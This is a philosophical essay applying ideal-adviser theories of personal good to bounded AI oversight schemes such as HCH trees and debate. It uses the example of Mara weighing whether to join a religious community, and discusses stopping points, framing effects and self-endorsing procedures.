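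## What gives a bounded overseer's verdict its authority

If the root of Mara's tree advises her to join the community, and Mara understands the reasons, she can still ask why this answer should count for more than the one she would have reached alone. One could reply that it comes from people who care about the same things she does, or that it draws on far more information than she has. Both are good replies, but it may be hard for one overseer to have that much more information and still care about the same things.

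### Two intuitions

Loeb saw a similar tension in full-information theories. Loeb thought these theories had survived years of clever counterexamples because they seem to satisfy two powerful intuitions. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be tied to her own motivations. The epistemological intuition is that better-informed motivations are an improvement on the ones she has now. Loeb argued that no single theory can satisfy both.

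In his view, Brandt's theory fails the epistemological intuition. That is plausible, since a desire that someone's parents drilled into her may survive no matter how often she confronts the facts, even if it isn't wise. Railton's theory does better, but it idealizes the adviser so much that it undermines the tie to the actual person's motivations, which Railton wanted to preserve.

Loeb was discussing definitions of a person's good, so applying his argument to bounded overseers extends it. Making an overseer more powerful gives Mara more reason to think its verdict improves on her own, but also weakens its tie to her. A single copy with fifteen minutes and nobody to consult is tied to Mara as closely as possible, but can only tell her what she would have thought after fifteen minutes. Galaxy Joe is at the other extreme, very powerful but only weakly tied to the person he advises.

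Practical versions of HCH have a similar trade-off, since a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable. paulfchristiano hoped that a "suitably prudent and wise" person could make it both safe and capable.

This trade-off is easier to relax than Loeb's. Mara might receive 100 answers, 90 sound and ten misleading, and be able to confirm 60 of the sound ones. If she trusts every answer, she accepts the ten misleading ones too. If she uses only the answers she can confirm, she avoids the misleading ones but loses 30 sound ones. A debate that helped her confirm another 20 sound answers would make her better informed without making her less careful. But better checking doesn't help when she is unsure whether a change in what she cares about would be an improvement.

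### How strict the dilemma is

The dilemma isn't strict, because some information can be gained without loosening the tie. As Lonnie's case shows, learning that he is dehydrated changes what he has reason to drink but not his wish to feel better. Much of what Mara needs to know, such as whether the community is in debt, is similar.

A tree can also gain power by adding people instead of enlarging one person's mind. An eleventh level would raise the number of copies from about 1.1 billion to 11 billion, and each copy would still be as close to Mara as before. The tie to Mara would weaken slightly, because questions and answers would pass through more steps. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving what Mara would endorse, the chance of getting from the root to the bottom and back without a failure falls from 0.83 to 0.82. That drop is small compared with the tenfold increase in work, though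 the root would still read only ten answers.

The dilemma is much harder to avoid when the information would change Mara's basic concerns. After years of prayer she might care less about her professional reputation. This would be a gain by her later standards but a loss by her present ones, unless she already wishes she cared less about it. Anyone who says the later standards are better because they are better informed is assuming the epistemological intuition, which is what is in dispute. Giving the copies more or less time can change how far their concerns differ from Mara's present ones, but it can't show whether the change is an improvement.

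Carlsmith describes an agent for whom none of this would be a problem, a robot called Clippy that maximizes paperclips. Its programmers have written that goal in a particular place in its code, so they could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check the code to make sure the goal was the same. People's values aren't stored separately like this. Mara's desires, habits, beliefs and loyalties are mixed together, so we can't hold her values fixed while improving everything else about her. Somebody first has to decide which of her tendencies are values and which are mistakes. Her dislike of obeying other people, for instance, might be either.

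### Where to stop

In a note to their LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author distinguish idealizing a person from extrapolating her. An idealized person has perfect characteristics, such as knowing every logical truth. An extrapolated person is whoever the actual person would become through certain changes or experiences, and she need not be ideal. The distinction matters here because full information is a characteristic with a natural limit, reached when someone knows every relevant fact. Consultation and debate are processes, so someone has to choose when they end.

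A commenter on paulfchristiano's post pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and amount of time she has to think. The original definition doesn't limit the depth of the tree, but any version that people could approximate must limit the depth, the number of queries and the length of answers. Debate also has settings, including the number of rounds, the word limit, the choice of judge and what the judge should reward.

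Giving each copy unlimited time would remove the arbitrariness, but it would also make her much like the ideal adviser. A tree avoids the original objections only by stopping earlier, and its definition doesn't determine how much earlier.

Carlsmith ran into this problem when he tried to specify a standard for his own values. He suggests that perhaps what is valuable for him is whatever he would want if ten copies of him thought about it for a thousand years. The copies would never take a step that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after thinking about that step for a thousand years. He then asks, "why not a hundred copies?" He could also ask for a billion years, or for more copies to check the checkers. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

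The checking alone grows very quickly. If the first ten copies take 1,000 steps between them, and checking each step takes ten copies a thousand years, the first round of checks requires 10 million years of work. If each of those checks also has 1,000 steps, the next round requires 10 billion years. The checking has to end at some point, which leaves some steps unchecked.

An arbitrary stopping point would do no harm if every reasonable one gave the same verdict. With five settings and five sensible values for each, there are 3,125 versions of Mara's tree. If nearly all of them give the verdict that she should stay in her job, it hardly matters which one she consults. But the designers could mislead her if they chose the settings after seeing the verdicts. If one version in twenty favors joining, designers who tried 45 versions at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that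 does.

Full-information theories are less open to this kind of abuse. Sobel points out that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to get particular answers would be unlikely to choose this one, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. But designers could run an approximate version of a tree, see what it recommended and adjust it. They should therefore fix the settings before anyone sees a verdict, and tell Mara how many of the other versions agree.

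Requiring an adviser to be fully informed also may not settle what the adviser would recommend, because many possible advisers may know all the facts and still disagree. A man who falls in love with someone who admires the Stoics may read Seneca, make new friends and end up with different values than he would otherwise have had. Carlsmith suspects that what fully informed people value might likewise depend on the order in which they learned the facts. They would also have to decide how to weigh competing desires, which the facts alone don't settle.

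### Procedures that approve of themselves

Mara could choose the settings herself, but Carlsmith finds problems both with using a person's actual attitudes to decide how to idealize her and with using her idealized attitudes.

Her actual attitudes may not give a clear answer, since she might favor long solitary reflection after reading one book and vigorous argument after reading another. And if her present opinion always determined which procedure was right, she could never discover that she had chosen a bad one. If she chose a tree with one-day copies and the root advised her to stop seeing her father altogether, she might reasonably take this as a sign that something was wrong with the tree.

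Using a person's idealized attitudes to choose how to idealize her is circular, because someone would first have to decide how to idealize those attitudes. It would be like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Carlsmith points out that it is also too permissive to accept any procedure that the resulting person would approve of, since brainwashing can pass that test.

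For example, Mara could apply this test to four trees whose copies get an hour, a day, a week and a month respectively. She asks the root of each tree how much time the copies should get.

| Time each copy has | Time the root recommends |
|---|---|
| An hour | A day |
| A day | A week |
| A week | A week |
| A month | A month |

The test is useful for ruling out an hour and a day, but not for choosing between a week and a month. If Mara starts with an hour and follows the recommendations, as in Christiano's method of small steps, she will end up at a week, but if she starts with a month, she will stay there. The community would probably pass the same test, since women who have lived there for twenty years tend to approve of how it formed them. Her profession might pass it too.

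Christiano hoped that the practical versions of HCH would be aligned with the person's enlightened judgment, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH". This is a sensible way to test an approximation, because it compares the trained system with the ideal it is supposed to imitate, but it can't test the ideal itself. If HCH evaluated itself and approved, we would learn only that it was one of the many procedures that endorse themselves.

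### The wording of the facts

In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, a person draws on logic, the accepted science of her day and other publicly available evidence. She has to represent to herself, "repeatedly and vividly", every piece of this information that would have the right kind of effect on her desires. Velleman objected that what an informed person wants also depends on how she represents the facts. If so, a list of everything she knows does not determine what she would want.

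Suppose Mara visits her father once a month, he is likely to live another ten years, and the community would allow one visit a year. A copy could report any of the following:

- Mara would see her father once a year.
- Mara would see her father ten more times.
- Mara would miss 110 of the 120 visits she would otherwise make.

Given those assumptions, all three describe the same future, and someone who knows one can work out the others. But "ten more times" may well affect Mara more than "once a year". Asking her to represent the facts vividly doesn't settle which wording to use, since she can imagine a yearly reunion as vividly as an absence. Repetition doesn't settle it either, and repeating one wording more often would give it an advantage.

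An ideal adviser with unlimited time could at least consider every wording, although someone would have to explain how the effects of the different wordings should combine. The root of a tree has 24 minutes for each answer and normally sees one wording. The copy who chose that wording may not have known that the question involved Mara's father. In a debate, the systems choose their words to win, but the judge usually hears a second version. If Alice says "once a year", Bob can reply "ten more times". His reply shows Mara another way to look at the same fact, though it doesn't expose a falsehood.

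A different advantage of trees is that researchers could measure how a report's wording affects people who have never seen the alternatives. Once Mara has read one version, she can't react to another as if she hadn't, but fresh copies of her can. Researchers could give one version to 100 roots and another to 100 more. If 70 in the first group advised joining and only 40 in the second did, the difference would be far too large to put down to chance.

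Mara would learn from this that she shouldn't rely much on either group, but she wouldn't learn which wording leads to the right desire. This is a serious problem for a theory on which the verdict makes joining good for her, because joining would be good under one wording and not under another. If the verdict is only evidence, the experiment reveals just a weakness in that evidence, and she can look for something less sensitive to wording.

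### Why idealize at all?

The force of the stopping problem also depends on whether the verdict is constitutive or evidential. Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005), the source of his watch comparison, is about this difference.

As Sobel explains it, Enoch poses a dilemma for subjectivists. If they say that actual desires determine what is good for people, they have a natural reason for their view but get many cases wrong. Idealized desires give better answers, but the obvious reason to improve a procedure is that there is an independent truth for it to find, and subjectivists deny that there is one.

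Enoch considers other ways to justify idealization. He argues that getting the right answers isn't enough to justify it, because philosophers could devise many different theories that get the same answers. People often try to imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it. But Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are finding out what is valuable. He leaves room for philosophers who think our ordinary idea of value is confused and want to replace it with a better one.

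Enoch's question applies to consultation trees too. Asking three copies the same question, or having another copy look for gaps, makes sense if there is a right answer that the first copy might miss. If the root's verdict made joining good for Mara, a tree whose copies overlooked the community's debts would be just as correct as one whose copies found them. A defender could reply that only a carefully checked tree's verdict determines Mara's good. But Enoch can then ask why careful checking matters, if not because careless copies tend to get something wrong.

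Sobel's reply to Enoch goes further than the comparison with ice cream. He argues that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the option as it is. If Mara wants to join a quiet, solvent community and the actual one is noisy and bankrupt, what she wants is not quite what she would get. Information corrects her picture of what the option is like, not how good it is, so Sobel can justify the correction without assuming that the option already has some value for her to discover.

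Enoch also thought that requiring a tie to the actual person favored actual desires. Sobel answers that a good can suit someone who doesn't yet want it. For example, visitors who ask local people where to eat don't feel alienated from a dish just because they hadn't heard of it before. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and philosophers are still arguing about informed preferences. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends these theories after several prominent authors had rejected them.

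Even if Sobel is right about full information, his argument doesn't easily extend to bounded overseers. He thinks the best reason for idealizing is that it would provide a perfect forecast of what each option would be like, and he accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide one. In 1994 he had doubted that anyone could have such a forecast. The copies in a tree work from other people's reports, so a tree isn't even meant to produce one.

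A defender of the tree could say that the root's picture is at least more accurate than Mara's. This is probably true, but the defense makes complete accuracy the standard and the tree a way of approximating it. The verdict would then be evidence of what a fully informed Mara would want, so doubts about whether she could exist, or whether her wishes matter, would still apply.

### Better than the alternatives

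Extrapolated volition, as crazy88 and a co-author present it, has to be reasonably accurate but not perfect. Carlsmith likewise says that his endless demand for more copies is an objection to a procedure whose result is supposed to *be* the truth about what is valuable for people, not to one that they might actually run or would be happy to trust over their present selves.

If a tree only has to be better than the alternatives, the stopping problem becomes a matter of weighing extra accuracy against extra work. Suppose Mara would choose the better option 60% of the time on her own, and trees whose copies had a day, a week and a month would choose it 70%, 74% and 75% of the time. All three trees would help her, but the designers might stop at a week, because a month would take about four times as much work for one more percentage point.

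Rosati's objection that an adviser may be too unlike the person she advises is also much weaker here. A doctor whose ambitions and religion differ from her patient's can still be right about what will make him well. He needs evidence that she is reliable and honest, not that she resembles him. The same standard applies to a parliament of possible selves or an adviser with slightly distorted memories.

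The objection about unusable advice remains just as strong, because an adviser whose role is only to inform Mara has to be able to inform her. If she can't understand the root's answer, or the debaters have stopped discussing her question, an overseer that is usually accurate doesn't help her.

Nobody knows the real percentages for decisions like Mara's, however, because researchers have no answer key for verdicts about how to live.

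Being better than the alternatives may also be too low a standard when a mistake would be permanent. According to crazy88 and the co-author, coherent extrapolated volition involves extrapolating what people want a single time and then acting on the result. An early AI system would use that result to decide what kind of superintelligence to create, so that people end up with what Yudkowsky calls "a Nice Place to Live". If the best available method had a 25% chance of getting this badly wrong, people would have good reason to delay the decision while they looked for a better method.

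Mara is safer if the community lets newcomers leave after a year. If a quarter of the trees' recommendations to join were wrong and the trial year revealed four out of five of these mistakes, only 5% of the recommendations would leave someone committed to the wrong life. But a trial year can't reveal every kind of mistake, because it may begin to change what she counts as a mistake.

### When HCH is the definition

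The objections return when someone uses HCH to define enlightened judgment. If the equation behind HCH has several solutions, that person has to say which one counts and why, whereas a designer who only wants good advice can try to steer the tree towards a sensible one.

Defining enlightened judgment as whatever the tree produces would also make some obvious mistakes impossible to describe. In the earlier example, two copies looked into Mara's savings and the community's finances, and their separate reports hid the danger that she could lose her home. If the root then advises her to join, we want to say that an enlightened Mara would have seen the danger and that the tree failed to find her judgment. But the definition rules this out, because it counts the root's advice as her enlightened judgment.

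Carlsmith describes a circularity that can also arise here. If "good" means whatever a person would believe to be good with full information, then a fully informed person who wonders whether pleasure is good can only ask what she herself believes, which is what she is trying to decide. A root who took HCH as the definition of her enlightened judgment could get stuck in the same way. To find out whether joining the community was wise, she would ask what HCH would say, but HCH's answer is whatever she herself answers. She can make progress only by thinking about the community instead of the definition.

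A more modest reading treats HCH as a stipulation, like the legal age of majority. The law needs a clear line, even though people don't suddenly mature on their eighteenth birthdays. Programmers also need a precise target for an AI system to approximate, and "what Mara would think if she were wiser" isn't precise enough. This reading fits the words "for now" in paulfchristiano's praise of HCH. It also lets people criticize the tree's verdict and replace HCH when they find something better.

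### Asking for less information

The objections to ideal advisers came from how much these advisers must know. Murphy observes that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, whereas Brandt's condition needs to include only "established facts". Sobel mentions two other modest conditions. Williams requires only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis requires only that she be able to imagine the options with complete accuracy.

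Some of these conditions would avoid much of the trouble. Brandt's would require Mara to know what she could learn from science and public evidence about the community and its effects on people like her. She wouldn't need to live a thousand lives or forget each one before starting the next. There might still be too many established facts for her to read, but a tree could help by dividing them among her copies. A bounded overseer seems better suited to meeting a condition like this than to imitating someone who knows everything.

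But modest conditions satisfy the epistemological intuition less well. If Lonnie had lived when doctors treated fevers by bleeding people, the accepted science of his day might have led him to want to be bled. We would say that bleeding was bad for him and that he couldn't have known it. That judgment would be hard to justify with a theory that included only the established facts of his time.

Murphy goes further, arguing that defenders of desire-based theories should give up idealized information altogether because the reasons for requiring it are inadequate. Donald Hubin's view, which Sobel discusses, shows how such a theory could deal with ignorance. On this view, what matters is what a person actually wants for its own sake. The man with the bottle of petrol presumably wants a pleasant drink, and petrol wouldn't give him one. If Mara joined and was disappointed, that might be a sign that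 she had never wanted community life for its own sake.

This would give bounded overseers a target that doesn't involve an ideal adviser. The copies would try to find out which option best satisfies the desires Mara already has. They are well placed to do this because they share those desires, and any verdict they reached would be evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the verdict.

Mara wants several things for their own sake, including her independence, time with her father and presumably prayer, and dividing up the question doesn't settle which of them should take priority. Hubin also has to explain why only desires of this kind count. Enoch thinks this restriction needs a justification as much as idealization does.

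Carlsmith answers that at some point people have to decide for themselves. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. People still have to choose how to respond to facts about what they would want under various conditions.

On this view, an overseer could have authority because Mara decides to give it authority. People in a dispute often agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's ruling, and the arbitrator doesn't have to be the wisest person imaginable for the agreement to count. Mara could choose a tree with one-week copies in the same way, knowing she might have chosen one-month copies. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how a choice like this differs from an arbitrary one. The choice would also have to be Mara's. If a company sets the lifespan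 of the copies or the rules of the debate, she has agreed to them only if someone has explained them to her and she was free to refuse.
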